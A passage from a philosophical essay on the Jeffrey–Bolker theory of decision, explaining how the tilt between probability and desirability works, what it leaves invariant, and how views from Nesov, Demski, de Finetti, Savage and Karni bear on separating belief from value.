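| Defeat | 0.5 | −1 | 0.25 | −2 |

Defeat is more likely than a win in normal time under the first pair of functions, but under the second pair, a win in normal time is more than twice as likely as defeat. Carla's preferences are the same under both pairs, so we can't tell from them which outcome she thinks is more likely.

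To find out when such a reversal is possible, subtract one new probability from the other:

P′(A) − P′(B) = [P(A) − P(B)] + c[Q(A) − Q(B)]

The difference between two probabilities is linear in c, so a comparison that holds at both limits of c holds for every permitted value. The probability of a normal-time win minus that of a defeat is −0.1 + 0.9c, so the win is likelier when c is above 1/9. When c is above 2/3, a later win is also likelier than a defeat. A normal-time win is likelier than a later win for every permitted c.

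Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, calls a comparison of this last sort "manifest". It holds in every representing pair, so an observer who knew all of Carla's preferences could infer that she is more confident of a normal-time win than of a later one. Comparisons between opposite ends of the ranking are not manifest. If A has the highest desirability and B the lowest, then P(B) goes to zero as the tilt approaches one limit and P(A) goes to zero as it approaches the other, so neither can be likelier in every representing pair.

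What we can infer about someone's beliefs on one subject depends on how strongly she feels about others. Suppose that Carla is also waiting for some medical results, and that her desirabilities now run from −10 to 10, while the figures for the match are as before. Her tilt can't exceed 1/10, which is just short of the 1/9 needed for a reversal. Even at that limit, a normal-time win has probability 0.44 and a defeat 0.45, so her preferences now reveal that she is more confident of a defeat.

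If A and B have the same product Q, the second bracket in the subtraction formula is zero, so the difference between their probabilities never changes, whatever the bounds. For example, a proposition with probability 0.5 and desirability 0.8 will always be exactly 0.1 more probable than one with probability 0.4 and desirability 1.

### What no transformation alters

As we have seen, every transformation in the family preserves the ranking of propositions. It also preserves the division between propositions better than the present prospects and those worse. In the normalised form, V′ = aV/(1 + cV), where a and the denominator are both positive, so V′ has the same sign as V.

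If the agent is indifferent between A and the tautology, V(A) is zero and P′(A) = P(A)(1 + 0) = P(A), so the probability of A cannot change. This is true of coin tosses the agent doesn't care about, and also of some propositions about things she does care about. For example, Ada and Ben are both neutral about "sun and heads, or rain and tails" because its good and bad parts cancel. Ada gives it a probability of 1/4 + 1/4 and Ben gives it 3/8 + 1/8, so both give it 1/2 even though they disagree about the weather.

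Broome uses Liapounoff's theorem to show that there are neutral propositions of every probability. In the diagram of arrows, the contradiction is at (0, 0) and the tautology at (1, 0). By convexity, every point on the line between them corresponds to some proposition, and all of these propositions are neutral. The agent's preferences therefore determine the probabilities of a complete scale of propositions, but she has no way of measuring everything else against that scale. For example, Ada thinks sun is exactly as likely as heads and Ben thinks it is more likely, but this difference doesn't show up in any of their preferences.

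Equally desirable propositions keep the ratio of their probabilities, even when they are not neutral. If A and B both have desirability v, then

P′(A)/P′(B) = [P(A)(1 + cv)]/[P(B)(1 + cv)] = P(A)/P(B).

This is why the probabilities of Carla's two kinds of win stay in a ratio of four to one, and why Ada and Ben agree about the coin. "Sun and heads" is exactly as good as "sun and tails", so if one of them thinks these equally likely, the other must too, and both give heads a probability of 1/2 given that it is sunny.

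The last invariant is a ratio of ratios that involves only desirabilities. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theory, it makes sense to say that Bangkok is three quarters of the way from Amsterdam to Cardiff in desirability, because changing the zero and unit preserves ratios of differences. A tilt does not preserve these ratios. For Ada, sun is 3 times as far above the present prospects as "sun, or rain and heads" is, and for Ben it is only 7/3 times as far. If we measure the same two propositions from rain instead, the ratio is 3/2 for Ada and 7/6 for Ben. Dividing the first ratio by the second gives 2 for both of them.

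Mathematicians call this ratio of ratios a cross-ratio. For four propositions A, B, C and D with different desirabilities, it is

[(V(A) − V(C))(V(B) − V(D))] / [(V(B) − V(C))(V(A) − V(D))].

The proof that the cross-ratio never changes uses the earlier formula for the difference between two new desirabilities, which is the old difference multiplied by ad − bc and divided by (cV + d) for each of the two propositions. The numerator and denominator of the cross-ratio are each a product of two differences, so both are multiplied by (ad − bc)² and divided by the (cV + d) terms for A, B, C and D. These factors cancel, leaving the cross-ratio of the original desirabilities.

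A desirability scale therefore needs three fixed points, one more than a thermometer. Joyce's statement of Bolker's theorem shows this clearly because he sets the unit so that a proposition with desirability 1 always keeps it. His formula for the new desirability is V(1 + c)/(1 + cV). With the present prospects at 0 and sun at 1, Ada has rain at −1 and Ben has it at −3. Other people with the same preferences could have it at −w for any positive w. Since the average has to be zero, P(sun) × 1 must equal P(rain) × w, so the probability of sun is w/(1 + w). If we knew how bad rain was for an agent compared with how good sun was, we could work out how likely the agent thought each was, but the preferences these people share don't determine the comparison or the probabilities.

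### When desirability has no limit

A photograph also preserves cross-ratios. In a photograph of evenly spaced posts along a straight road, the posts crowd together towards the horizon. This changes the distances between them and the ratios of those distances, but not the cross-ratio of any four posts. Jeffrey (1990), in the paperback of *The Logic of Decision*, calls changes of this kind perspective transformations. A photograph can also fit an endless road into a picture of finite width, and something similar happens with desirabilities that have no upper limit.

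Suppose Dora tosses a fair coin until it lands tails and wins a prize for each head. She values each prize equally. On average she gets one head, so "no heads" has desirability −1, "one head" has 0, "two heads" has 1, and so on without limit. The table compares these numbers with the result of a tilt of 1/2.

| Heads | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | −1 | 1/4 | −2 |
| 1 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
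| 2 | 1/8 | 1 | 3/16 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/16 | 2 | 1/8 | 1 |
| 4 | 1/32 | 3 | 5/64 | 6/5 |
| 10 | 1/2,048 | 9 | 11/4,096 | about 1.64 |

The new desirabilities approach 2 but never reach it. So Dora, who values each prize as much as the one before, has the same preferences as someone for whom additional prizes quickly lose value and who thinks long runs of heads are likelier than she does. In general, if V has no upper limit, any permitted positive tilt keeps V′ below a/c.

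The exchange also works in the other direction. If V is bounded above by M but never reaches it, we can use the endpoint c = −1/M. The denominator 1 − V/M then approaches zero near the top of the ranking, so V′ has no upper limit. The ranking therefore does not determine whether desirability is unbounded on one side, which depends on the representing pair we choose. Broome concludes that unboundedness "need not imply extreme desirability, whatever that might mean".

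If a ranking's desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, however, c must be 0. If c were positive, some proposition would have a desirability below −1/c, and its new probability would be negative. If c were negative, the same would happen to some proposition with a desirability above −1/c. Probability is therefore unique, and Bolker's plane touches the cone along a single ray. No transformation can remove this kind of unboundedness, since the tilt must be zero. Bolker (1998), in notes for a talk also called *The Logic of Decision*, calls this case "classic uniqueness" and the ordinary case, in which the tilt can vary, "weird".

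Broome gives an example that we can picture as a dial that will stop somewhere between 0 and 1, with the probability of each stretch equal to its length. The desirability of a stretch is the average over it of log x − log(1 − x), where x is the position on the dial and the logarithms are natural. The whole dial has desirability zero. The bottom thousandth has a desirability of only about −7.9, and the bottom millionth only about −14.8, but short enough stretches at the bottom are as bad as we like, and by symmetry short enough stretches at the top are as good as we like. A tilt of 1/10 would multiply the probability of the bottom ten-thousandth, whose desirability is about −10.2, by about 1 − 1.02, which is negative. A smaller tilt would give a negative probability to some shorter stretch at the bottom.

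Broome complains that neither Bolker nor Jeffrey has said what a person with unbounded preferences would be like. Her ranking must have no best or worst proposition, but this is not enough to make her preferences unbounded. Suppose another person watches the same dial, and the desirability of a stretch for him is the average of 2x − 1 over it. He has no best or worst proposition either, since we can always take a stretch nearer the end. Yet all his desirabilities lie between −1 and 1, and his tilt can take any value from −1 to 1, endpoints included. Jeffrey found a condition on preferences that is necessary and sufficient for them to be unbounded, but Broome finds it "intuitively opaque". Without a clearer condition, it is hard to judge how common unbounded preferences are.

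Joyce thinks that no rational agent should have unbounded preferences, because of the St Petersburg paradox. In one version, a coin is tossed until it lands tails, and the value of the prize doubles with each further toss. Each possible length of the game adds the same amount to its expected value, and there are infinitely many possible lengths, so the expected value is infinite. An agent with bounded preferences avoids the problem because the prizes can't keep doubling in value. If Joyce is right, the freedom to tilt is normal for rational agents.

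Most theories of expected utility exclude unbounded values for this reason. The forum essay *utility need not be bounded* observes that the Jeffrey–Bolker system is an exception. Other theories let us attach any prize to any event, so we can always construct the St Petersburg game if there are prizes of unlimited value. Jeffrey's theory has no such arbitrary gambles, so ever better prizes need not come with probabilities that make the average infinite. Dora's prizes, for example, grow without limit, but her game has a finite value. The averaging axiom forbids any proposition from having an infinite value.

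Jeffrey also argued that nobody could honestly offer the St Petersburg game, since nobody could cover the prizes. The same argument would rule out Dora's game, which causes no trouble, because nobody could cover an unlimited number of her prizes either. The better defence of unbounded preferences is that the theory does not require an agent to regard the St Petersburg game as possible. But an agent with unbounded preferences who gave any positive probability to playing such a game would violate the axioms. To remain coherent, she must rule it out altogether, which seems a lot to ask and makes unbounded preferences a weak basis for a general claim that preferences determine beliefs.

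### A stronger claim of uniqueness

The uniqueness of probability depends heavily on desirability being unbounded. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, use the Jeffrey–Bolker framework to model an agent who is unsure of her own values and can refine them by dividing a coarse proposition into finer ones. They state in a footnote to their account of Bolker's theorem that the representation is unique "up to positive affine transformation of U with compensating positive scalar rescaling of P", where U is desirability and a positive affine transformation changes its zero and unit.

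The conditions they list do not justify this, because none of them makes preferences unbounded. The conditions are Bolker's axioms of ordering, averaging, impartiality and continuity, and a complete atomless algebra. Ada and Ben satisfy all these conditions, yet no change of zero and unit turns Ada's evenly spaced desirabilities for sun, the present prospects and rain into Ben's unevenly spaced ones.

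The second half of the footnote is also mistaken. If we multiply every probability by the same number, the tautology keeps its probability of 1 only if that number is 1. A tilt multiplies different probabilities by different factors. The footnote would be correct if it left out the rescaling of P and covered only preferences unbounded in both directions.

The mistake matters for how we read one of their principles, which says that an agent's present valuation of an act should equal the average of the valuations she expects to have after refining it. Suppose an act now has desirability 1, and she thinks refinement is equally likely to raise this to 3 or lower it to −1. The average is 1, as the principle requires. If we apply a tilt of 1/2 to all three valuations, they become 2/3, 6/5 and −2. If the two outcomes are still equally likely, their average is now −2/5, and she seems to violate the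 principle. To restore it, we also have to tilt her probabilities for the two outcomes, from 1/2 each to 5/6 and 1/6, which gives 5/6 × 6/5 − 1/6 × 2 = 2/3. So the principle can hold for every representing pair, provided that we transform her opinions about how her values will turn out along with all her other beliefs.

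## The view that belief and value are two parts of one thing

Ada and Ben have all the same preferences about their picnic, yet we have described them as disagreeing about the weather. One response to Bolker's theorem is that this description is mistaken. On this view, each of them has a single attitude to sun and rain, which their preferences express, and dividing it into a belief and a value is like choosing where to draw the axes on a map.

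The argument for this view assumes that preferences are the facts a decision theory has to explain. Ada's probabilities and desirabilities explain her preferences, but Ben's explain them equally well, and so does every other pair that represents them. Nothing in the ranking shows that one of the two measures behind it stands for belief, either. So if preferences are the only facts, there is no fact about how likely Ada thinks sun is.

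### Exchanging the two measures

In the normalised form, Q is sometimes negative and P never is, which seems to mark P as the measure that stands for belief. Vladimir Nesov, the forum contributor who noticed in 2009 that probability and utility can be mixed, removed this difference by choosing another zero. He added a constant to make every utility positive, then set the unit so that the average utility was 1. The product of probability and utility, which Nesov called "shouldness", is then always positive and adds up to 1 over all the possibilities, so it is a probability measure too.

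Ada gives sun a desirability of 1 and rain −1. If we add 2 to each and halve the results, we get 3/2 and 1/2, which average 1. Multiplying these by her probabilities, both 1/2, gives sun a shouldness of 3/4 and rain 1/4, which are Ben's probabilities. In general, adding k to the normalised desirabilities, dividing by k and multiplying by P gives P(1 + V/k), the probability that results from a tilt of 1/k. So every shouldness measure is the probability function of some other representing pair.

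We can even swap the two measures. Let Ada's shouldness be the new P, and let the new Q be her old probability with a minus sign, which preserves the ranking. The new desirabilities are −(1/2)/(3/4) = −2/3 for sun and −(1/2)/(1/4) = −2 for rain. Adding 1 and doubling gives 2/3 and −2, which are Ben's desirabilities.

Nesov also observed that evidence affects both measures in the same way. When an agent learns B, she sets aside the worlds in which B is false and rescales the probabilities of the remaining worlds so that they add up to 1. She can do the same with shouldness, and the ratio of the two results still ranks propositions correctly.

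He concluded that a prior, the set of probabilities an agent has before she takes account of evidence, is part of a preference. For example, Eve thinks acceptance and revision equally likely and would rather hear of an acceptance, so she must prefer "accepted or rejected" to "revision or rejected", whatever the exact desirabilities are. If she instead gave acceptance a probability of 1/20 and revision 9/20, with desirabilities of 8, 2 and −5 as before, "accepted or rejected" would come to about −3.8 and "revision or rejected" to about −1.7, which reverses her preference. With her original probabilities, a change in her values could reverse it only by changing the order in which she ranks the three verdicts.

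Nesov concluded that the problem of choosing a prior is part of the larger problem of formalising preference, and that it cannot be solved completely without considering values. Since values are very complicated, he expected no simple answer about priors either.

Eve's case alone doesn't establish this view, since someone who thinks beliefs and values are entirely separate would also expect her preferences to depend on both. The conclusion rests on the two measures being able to change places, and Nesov later limited its scope. He said it applies when we start with an agent's preferences or decision procedure. The agent then can't use a probability that conflicts with them. If we start only with a world and a vague idea of how to act in it, probability is much more independent of preference. This is a large concession, because people are often in that position, still deciding what to prefer,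 and they usually begin by asking what is likely.

### A strong claim and a modest one

Scott Garrabrant developed Nesov's observation into the picture of propositions as arrows, and Abram Demski wrote it up in 2018. If only the order of the slopes matters, asking for a proposition's real probability is like asking for the real horizontal coordinate of a dot on blank paper. Demski wrote that the picture suggests probability and utility are inseparable and have no meaning in isolation. He also found it natural to think of probability as a measure of how much an agent cares about what happens in particular worlds. On this reading, Ben gives more weight than Ada does to how things go if it is sunny, but he does not expect sun more than she does.

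A reader objected that the axes are not quite arbitrary, because all the arrows must lie on one side of some line through the origin, and the direction perpendicular to that line gives probability. Demski replied that this would restore the distinction between probability and value if there were only one such line, but usually there are several. His reply holds for agents with bounded preferences. For an agent whose preferences are unbounded in both directions, there is only one line, so probability has a meaning of its own.

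Even Ada's preferences determine that heads has a probability of 1/2. So it would be more accurate to say that an agent believes only what holds in every probability–desirability pair that represents her preferences. Joyce calls a thesis of this kind "Manifestation" and rejects it. The thesis implies that Carla, the football supporter, has no opinion about whether a normal-time win is more likely than a defeat.

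Demski later said that much of the point of his post was instead that it is practical to treat agents as having expected values for everything without having a utility function that these are expectations of. Von Neumann and Morgenstern need a utility function because they ask the agent to judge arbitrary lotteries, and the function turns any set of odds into an expected value. Jeffrey asks the agent only to compare propositions, given the beliefs it already has. Demski thinks this is closer to how people reason, since we can compare events fairly easily but can hardly compare two complete descriptions of a world.

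The example of the dial supports this modest claim. One observer's desirabilities were averages of 2x − 1 over stretches of the dial. If we changed this function's value at the midpoint from 0 to a million, none of the averages would change. So we cannot infer from his preferences how good it would be for the dial to stop exactly there.

The modest claim does not imply the strong claim that there is no fact about credence. The other person watching the dial doesn't need a value for each exact point either, but her preferences are unbounded in both directions, so they determine all her probabilities. Nor does the strong claim depend on the modest one, since Nesov's original argument used a finite set of possibilities, each with its own utility, and he could still mix probability with value.

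### Betting rates

An older tradition also combines belief with value, but it starts from money. In 1937, the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti defined your probability for an event as the price at which you would be equally willing to buy or sell a ticket that pays one unit of money if the event happens. Suppose you price a £1 ticket on sun at 60p and a £1 ticket on rain at 50p. Someone can sell you both for £1.10, and you will collect only £1 whatever the weather. A guaranteed profit at your expense is called arbitrage. De Finetti proved that your prices prevent arbitrage exactly when they obey the laws of probability (Nau and McCardle, 1991, *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*). He proposed that probability has no meaning beyond such prices.

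De Finetti also wrote that "probability does not exist". In *What De Finetti Really Meant When He Said "PROBABILITY DOES NOT EXIST"*, Costa points out that De Finetti was denying only that probability is an objective property of the world. In *De Finetti was Right*, Nau (2001) goes further and argues that there is no measure of pure belief either, only betting rates for money, which depend partly on how much the bettor values money in different circumstances. Nau does not think this causes problems in practice.

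A betting rate combines belief and value. Suppose Fay lives beside a river and thinks the probability of a flood tomorrow is 1/2. A pound would be worth three times as much to her in a flood, because she would have repairs to pay for. If a pound in dry weather counts as one unit of value, a ticket that pays £1 in a flood is worth 1/2 × 3 = 1.5 units to her, and a ticket that pays £1 in dry weather is worth 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. A pound she is certain to have is worth the sum, 2 units. She will therefore pay 1.5/2 of a pound, or 75p, for the flood ticket and 25p for the other. Someone who treated these prices as her probabilities would get 3/4 for a flood and 1/4 for dry weather, although she believes the two are equally likely.

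Economists call these numbers risk-neutral probabilities, because the prices would seem fair to someone who had these probabilities and was indifferent to risk. To calculate them, we multiply the probability of each state by the value of an extra pound in that state, then rescale the results to add up to 1. The bets must be small, since a large win would change how much Fay needed the next pound.

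We can't tell what she believes from her prices. Gus would offer the same prices if he gave the flood a probability of 3/4 and valued a pound equally whether or not it flooded. So would Hal, who gives the flood a probability of 9/10 but thinks a pound would be worth only a third as much in a flood, because the shops would be shut. Nau and McCardle cite a finding by Kadane and Winkler that virtually any method of eliciting probabilities through transactions has this problem if the person's wealth is connected with the event. This is a practical problem because people often have a stake in the events we most want to ask them about.

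But we can often give Fay good advice without separating her beliefs from her values. Suppose she can hire a pump for £60 that would save her £100 in a flood and be useless otherwise, and that these sums are too small to change the value of a pound to her. Hiring it would gain her £40 in a flood and lose her £60 in dry weather. Using her beliefs and values, we get (1/2 × 3 × 40) − (1/2 × 1 × 60) = 30, so she should hire it. Using her betting rates, we get (3/4 × 40) − (1/4 × 60) = 15, which is the same answer in a different unit. An adviser who knew only that she thought the chances were even, and who counted all pounds equally, would get 20 − 30 = −10 and wrongly tell her not to hire it.

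Nau (1995) makes this point generally in *Coherent decision analysis with inseparable probabilities and utilities*. Small bets only partly separate an agent's beliefs from her values, because the value of money distorts both, but they contain enough information to find her best decision. Nau later shows that she can also update her betting rates by Bayes' rule if she has no separate stake in the evidence. For example, if a forecast is twice as likely before a flood as before dry weather, hearing it moves Fay's betting odds on a flood from 3:1 to 6:1, and we can calculate this without knowing how likely she originally thought a flood was.

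These results show that we often don't need to know Fay's beliefs on their own, but they don't show that she has none. Nau and McCardle's formula for a risk-neutral probability starts with the agent's "true" probability and multiplies it by the value of money, and our calculation for Fay also had to start with a belief.

### How far betting rates resemble a tilt

One reader of Demski's post suggested risk-neutral probabilities as an example of the exchange between probability and utility. They resemble a tilt in one way. We get Fay's betting rates by multiplying her probability of a flood by 3/2 and her probability of dry weather by 1/2. If we also divide the value of a pound in each state by that state's factor, it becomes 2 in both, and the products of probability and value are still 1.5 and 0.5. The tilt that turned Ada's outlook into Ben's used the same two factors.

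However, a tilt multiplies a probability by 1 + cV, which depends on how good or bad the proposition is, while the risk-neutral factor depends on how useful money would be if the proposition were true. Suppose Fay also fears a quarantine, which she considers just as likely and as bad as a flood, but money would be no use to her in quarantine. She will pay more for a ticket on the flood, so her betting rates for the two disasters differ. A tilt could not produce this difference, because it preserves the ratio between the probabilities of equally desirable propositions.

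Fay's beliefs are even harder to infer from her betting rates than from her whole ranking of propositions, because betting rates reflect only her choices among small bets and leave out how much she minds whether the river floods. If we know only how she bets, we can give the states any positive probabilities that add up to 1 and adjust the value of a pound in each state to compensate. With ten states, we could choose nine of the probabilities. If we know her whole ranking, which a tilt preserves, Bolker's theorem leaves only one number to choose, the tilt.

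Still, if Fay will trade tickets on every state, her prices determine a unique set of risk-neutral probabilities, because we have agreed to count a pound as the same amount in every state. The ranking of propositions provides no such unit, so it does not determine a unique value of the tilt in the same way.

### What Jeffrey concluded

The rotation bears Jeffrey's name, but he was more cautious about its philosophical meaning than Demski is in his post. In *Bayesianism with a Human Face*, Jeffrey contrasts his theory with Savage's, in which preferences determine a single probability function. In Jeffrey's theory, even a complete ranking, which no human being could have, normally determines an infinite set of probability functions. He says that we can naturally identify the agent's belief state with this set. Ada's degree of belief in sun would then be a range, while her degree of belief in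 heads would be exactly 1/2. Jeffrey discusses this in *The Logic of Decision* under the name "quantization".

Jeffrey connects the proposal to a thesis he calls the primacy of practical reason, according to which belief states are the same if they correspond to identical preference rankings. By this standard, Ada and Ben have the same belief state. But Jeffrey adds, "I do not insist on that thesis". He recommends it only as intelligible and clearly Bayesian, and cites the philosopher Frank Ramsey, who wanted to measure belief as a basis of action. The thesis is about when two belief states are the same, and doesn't imply that probability measures caring.

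Joyce thinks that when Jeffrey wrote the first edition of *The Logic of Decision*, he shared the common view that the rules of rational belief can be derived from rules for rational desire. The book's axioms do concern only preference. But Joyce says this view does not fit comfortably with Jeffrey's system, because the probabilities in it are not unique.

Jeffrey had another reason to represent beliefs by sets of probability functions. Real preferences are fragmentary, so they would not determine a single function even if Savage's theory were right. In one of his examples, someone prefers C to D, D to the tautology, the tautology to "not C", and "not C" to "not D". For instance, C could be winning a raffle and D passing a driving test. Winning the raffle would be better news than passing the test, but failing the test would be worse news than not winning the raffle.

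It follows that she thinks a win in the raffle is less likely than a pass in the test. If we set the desirability of her present prospects at zero, the products for C and "not C" cancel, so

P(C)/P(not C) = −V(not C)/V(C).

The same holds for D. Since V(C) is larger than V(D), and V(not C) is closer to zero than V(not D), the odds on C must be lower than the odds on D. If this is all we know about her preferences, we can represent her belief state by the set of all probability functions that assign C a lower probability than D.

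A defender of the strong claim could reply that such sets separate belief and value too much, because each probability function belongs with particular desirabilities. For example, Eve was indifferent between a revision and "accepted, or rejected and the spinner lands in a certain three sevenths of the dial". If we combine her original probabilities with the desirabilities that result from a tilt of 1/10, the mixed proposition has a desirability of about −2.2, well below that of a revision, and she is no longer indifferent. So separate lists of her possible beliefs and values would leave out which beliefs go with which values, and her preferences contain that information.

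### Two objections

Another of Demski's readers suspected that the argument was a trick with names. We start with only a ranking, write down some function that encodes it, split the function into a ratio and call the denominator "probability". The reader asked why being able to rewrite that ratio in other ways should tell us anything about belief.

The procedure is harder than this makes it sound, because most functions that encode a ranking are not ratios of measures. Suppose we cube all Ada's desirabilities, which keeps them in the same order. Sun is still 1, the tautology 0 and rain −1, but "sun, or rain and heads" falls from 1/3 to 1/27. For the tautology to be 0, sun and rain must each have probability 1/2. For the mixed proposition to be 1/27, "rain and heads" must have probability 13/28. By the same calculation, so must "rain and tails". But these two propositions together make up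 rain, whose probability is only 14/28. So P must meet strict conditions to appear in the ratio at all, and it assigns sensible probabilities to coin tosses and to propositions that the agent ranks equally.

The complaint about the name is harder to answer. If P stands for belief only because we decided to call it "probability", then when we exchange P and Q we learn only about our notation, not about Ada. To avoid this, a defender of the strong claim must say that Ada's beliefs are nothing more than what her preferences determine. The defender assumed this by treating preferences as the only facts, and Bolker's theorem does not prove it.

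A related objection is that a free choice of coordinates never shows, by itself, that two quantities are really one. If we know only that a rectangular room has an area of 12 square metres, it could be 3 metres by 4 or 2 metres by 6. Yet the room has a definite length and width that we could measure. In the normalised form, Q is related to P and V as the area is to the length and width.

Sometimes it is reasonable to conclude that there is no further fact. Physicists gave up the idea that the Earth has an absolute speed through empty space because no experiment of any kind could detect one. The strong claim about credence needs equally broad support. It requires that nothing else about Ada helps to show which representing pair is hers, including how likely she says sun is, how surprised she is when it rains, and how she reasons about the clouds.

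Ada's complete ranking is also probably no better established than her opinion about the weather. We can ask her whether she expects rain, but nobody has ever observed a person's ranking of every proposition in an atomless algebra. Demski acknowledges that requiring preferences between any two events might be a little absurd, and he would like a theory that required preferences only about things the agent can control.

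## The view that a richer set of preferences separates belief from value

Another response to Bolker's theorem is that Ada and Ben look alike only because we have not asked them enough questions. So far they have compared pieces of news. If we also asked them to compare bets, one might prefer a bet that the other did not, and we could infer which of them is more confident of sun. On this view, beliefs and values are distinct, and we can infer both from enough preferences.

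The view appeals to anyone who thinks that preferences are our only evidence about beliefs. Economists have traditionally thought so, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests this may be one of the main reasons they have largely ignored Jeffrey's theory. They have preferred Savage's theory, which includes a theorem that derives a single probability function from a preference ranking.

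### Finding a belief with a fixed prize

In Savage's theory, states are the features of the world that the agent is unsure about and cannot control, and outcomes are the good or bad things that could happen to her. An act assigns an outcome to every state. Going for a walk without an umbrella, for example, assigns a miserable wet walk to rain and a very comfortable walk to dry weather. The value of an act f is the average utility of its outcomes, weighted by the probabilities of the states:

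U(f) = P(s₁)u(f(s₁)) + P(s₂)u(f(s₂)) + …

The agent has to rank all assignments of outcomes to states, whether or not she could carry them out. These include constant acts, which assign the same outcome to every state.

Suppose also that a cake is worth 1 to both Ada and Ben, whatever the weather. Each can bet on sun or on a fair coin landing heads, with a cake as the prize. The bet on heads is worth 1/2 to both of them. The bet on sun is worth 1/2 to Ada and 3/4 to Ben, so Ada is indifferent and Ben prefers to bet on sun. To measure Ben's confidence exactly, we can replace the coin with a spinner and enlarge the winning sector until he is indifferent between the two bets. This happens when the sector covers three quarters of the dial.

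Savage used such choices to define comparative belief. An agent considers one event at least as likely as another if she is at least as willing to stake the better of two outcomes on it. This definition makes sense only if the choice of prize does not matter. If she would prefer to stake a cake on sun rather than on heads, she should also prefer to stake a bicycle on sun rather than on heads. Broome compares this postulate with impartiality, the axiom Bolker needs for his test of equal probability. In the notes for his 1998 talk, Bolker called impartiality a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles".

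Even so, Savage's test can compare any two events, including sun and rain, because in his theory the prize replaces whatever the state would otherwise have brought. When we joined acceptance to "revision, spring", Eve still had to consider how good a revision would be, so our test worked only for propositions that she ranked equally.

### Letting a coin decide the weather

Broome reports that Bolker and Jeffrey gave a similar explanation of why their theory determines probability less tightly than others do. In other theories, the agent ranks gambles that attach any outcome to any state, or give any outcome any probability. This is a richer set of preferences, but many of the gambles could not happen. Broome's example is a gamble in which tomorrow's weather will be fine if a coin lands heads, which nobody can arrange because coins don't affect the weather.

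Ada and Ben would disagree about a gamble on a fair coin in which heads brings sun and tails brings rain. For Ada, the gamble is worth (1/2 × 1) − (1/2 × 1) = 0, the same as her present prospects. For Ben, it is worth (1/2 × 2/3) − (1/2 × 2) = −2/3. He would rather not take it, because he already expects sun.

Jeffrey's theory includes a proposition that sounds similar to the gamble, "sun and heads, or rain and tails", and Ada and Ben are both neutral about it. If Ben learns that the proposition is true, he knows that the coin and the weather will match, but his odds on sun stay at three to one, whereas the gamble would make them even. Ada and Ben can agree about every disjunction while disagreeing about the gamble because propositions keep their relative probabilities when they combine in a disjunction.

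One family of impossible gambles would be enough to determine the tilt. If we replace the coin with a spinner, Ben will be indifferent between the gamble and his present prospects when the chance of sun is 3/4, so by von Neumann and Morgenstern's method his present prospects are three quarters of the way from rain to sun in desirability. Ada's are halfway. The ranking of propositions did not contain this comparison between the gamble and present prospects.

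*Subjective naturalism in decision theory* quotes Jeffrey as saying that the main virtue of his theory is that it does not rely on gambles or on any other idea that involves causes. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about events or lotteries that they feel cannot occur.

Some of Savage's acts are contradictory, not just causally impossible. For a bet to reveal a belief, the prize must be worth the same in every state, which may require describing the prize in detail. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of lemonade, which is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather". But since the agent must rank every assignment of outcomes to states, she must also rank an act that gives her lemonade in hot weather if the weather is cold. Likewise, the constant act that gives her a miserable wet walk in every state has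 her soaked by rain on a dry day. Describing outcomes in more detail creates more of these contradictions.

### Are the extra preferences really hers?

A defender of Savage can reply that people compare imaginary things all the time. Samet and Schmeidler point out that preferences between acts are nearly always hypothetical, because we can't take every pair of acts and give someone a choice between just those two. Preferences between propositions are hypothetical too. Eve can't choose the journal's verdict, but she can say which one she would choose. So Ben can presumably say whether he would let a coin decide the weather.

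This reply is fair, but Ben has more to imagine than Eve does. Eve can picture an acceptance without changing her mind about how journals work. Ben has to picture a world in which coins control the weather, and decide how much a sunny day there would resemble an ordinary one. His desirability for sun is an average over the ways a sunny day might come about, weighted by his actual beliefs, and none of those ways involves a coin causing it. If he values the coin's sunshine at exactly 2/3, he is assuming that its cause makes no difference. He might instead find coin-controlled weather eerie, and his answer would then partly reflect that feeling.

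Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, argues that people construct their preferences. He regards an expected utility analysis as an argument by analogy, which compares someone's problem to that of a gambler in a pure game of chance and may or may not be convincing. If Shafer is right, Ben's answer about the coin may only show how Ben extends his opinions to a strange case when asked. But the same is true of many comparisons in a complete ranking of propositions, so this is not a reason to prefer Jeffrey's theory.

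Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein side with Jeffrey in *Subjective naturalism in decision theory* (2025). They use "austerity" to mean leaving out whatever the agent thinks impossible. Savage's theory does badly by this standard because it requires preferences about acts such as one that leads to nuclear war if it rains and an alien attack if it doesn't.

A reader asked how austerity could be reconciled with thinking about what might have been. One of the three replied that such thinking is often useful because it informs later choices. Suppose you choose between two rooms and then find that the other one contained $100. The thought that you should have entered it is useful because it may help you choose between the next pair of rooms. This seems a good account of ordinary regrets, but it does not help with the gamble on the weather, since Ben expects no later occasion on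 which a coin will decide whether it rains.

Including the impossible gambles has a drawback, because Ben can rank them only by adding assumptions to his current outlook. That makes his ranking of them a different kind of evidence from his ranking of propositions. But ignoring his answer would go too far. If he says without hesitation that he wouldn't leave the weather to a coin because it will probably be sunny anyway, we learn something about him that we couldn't learn from his ranking of propositions.

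### Karni's argument

Even if we accept all of Savage's acts, a bet reveals Ada's probability for sun only if a cake is worth as much to her in the sun as in the rain. Karni (2008) argues in *A Theory of Bayesian Decision Making* that Savage's axioms do not guarantee this.

Choose any positive number γ(s) for each state s, as long as the numbers are bounded. Multiply the probability of each state by its γ(s), and divide the results by their total, E, so that they add up to 1. Then divide the utility of every outcome in each state by the same γ(s). The contribution of a state to the value of an act is now

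[P(s)γ(s)/E] × [u(f(s))/γ(s)] = P(s)u(f(s))/E.

The γ(s) cancels, so each contribution is the original one divided by E. Since E is the same for every act, the agent's preferences between acts have not changed.

Suppose, for example, that Iris gives sun a probability of 3/4, and that a cake is worth 2/3 to her if it is sunny but 2 if it rains, because it would cheer her up. Her numbers are Ada's with γ equal to 3/2 for sun and 1/2 for rain. A cake if it is sunny is worth 3/4 × 2/3 = 1/2 to her, and a cake if it rains is worth 1/4 × 2 = 1/2, so she is indifferent between the two bets, just as Ada is. By Savage's test, Iris thinks sun and rain equally likely, although she thinks sun is three times as likely. Fay's bets on the flood raise the same problem, but here it affects Savage's whole ranking and not only small sums of money.

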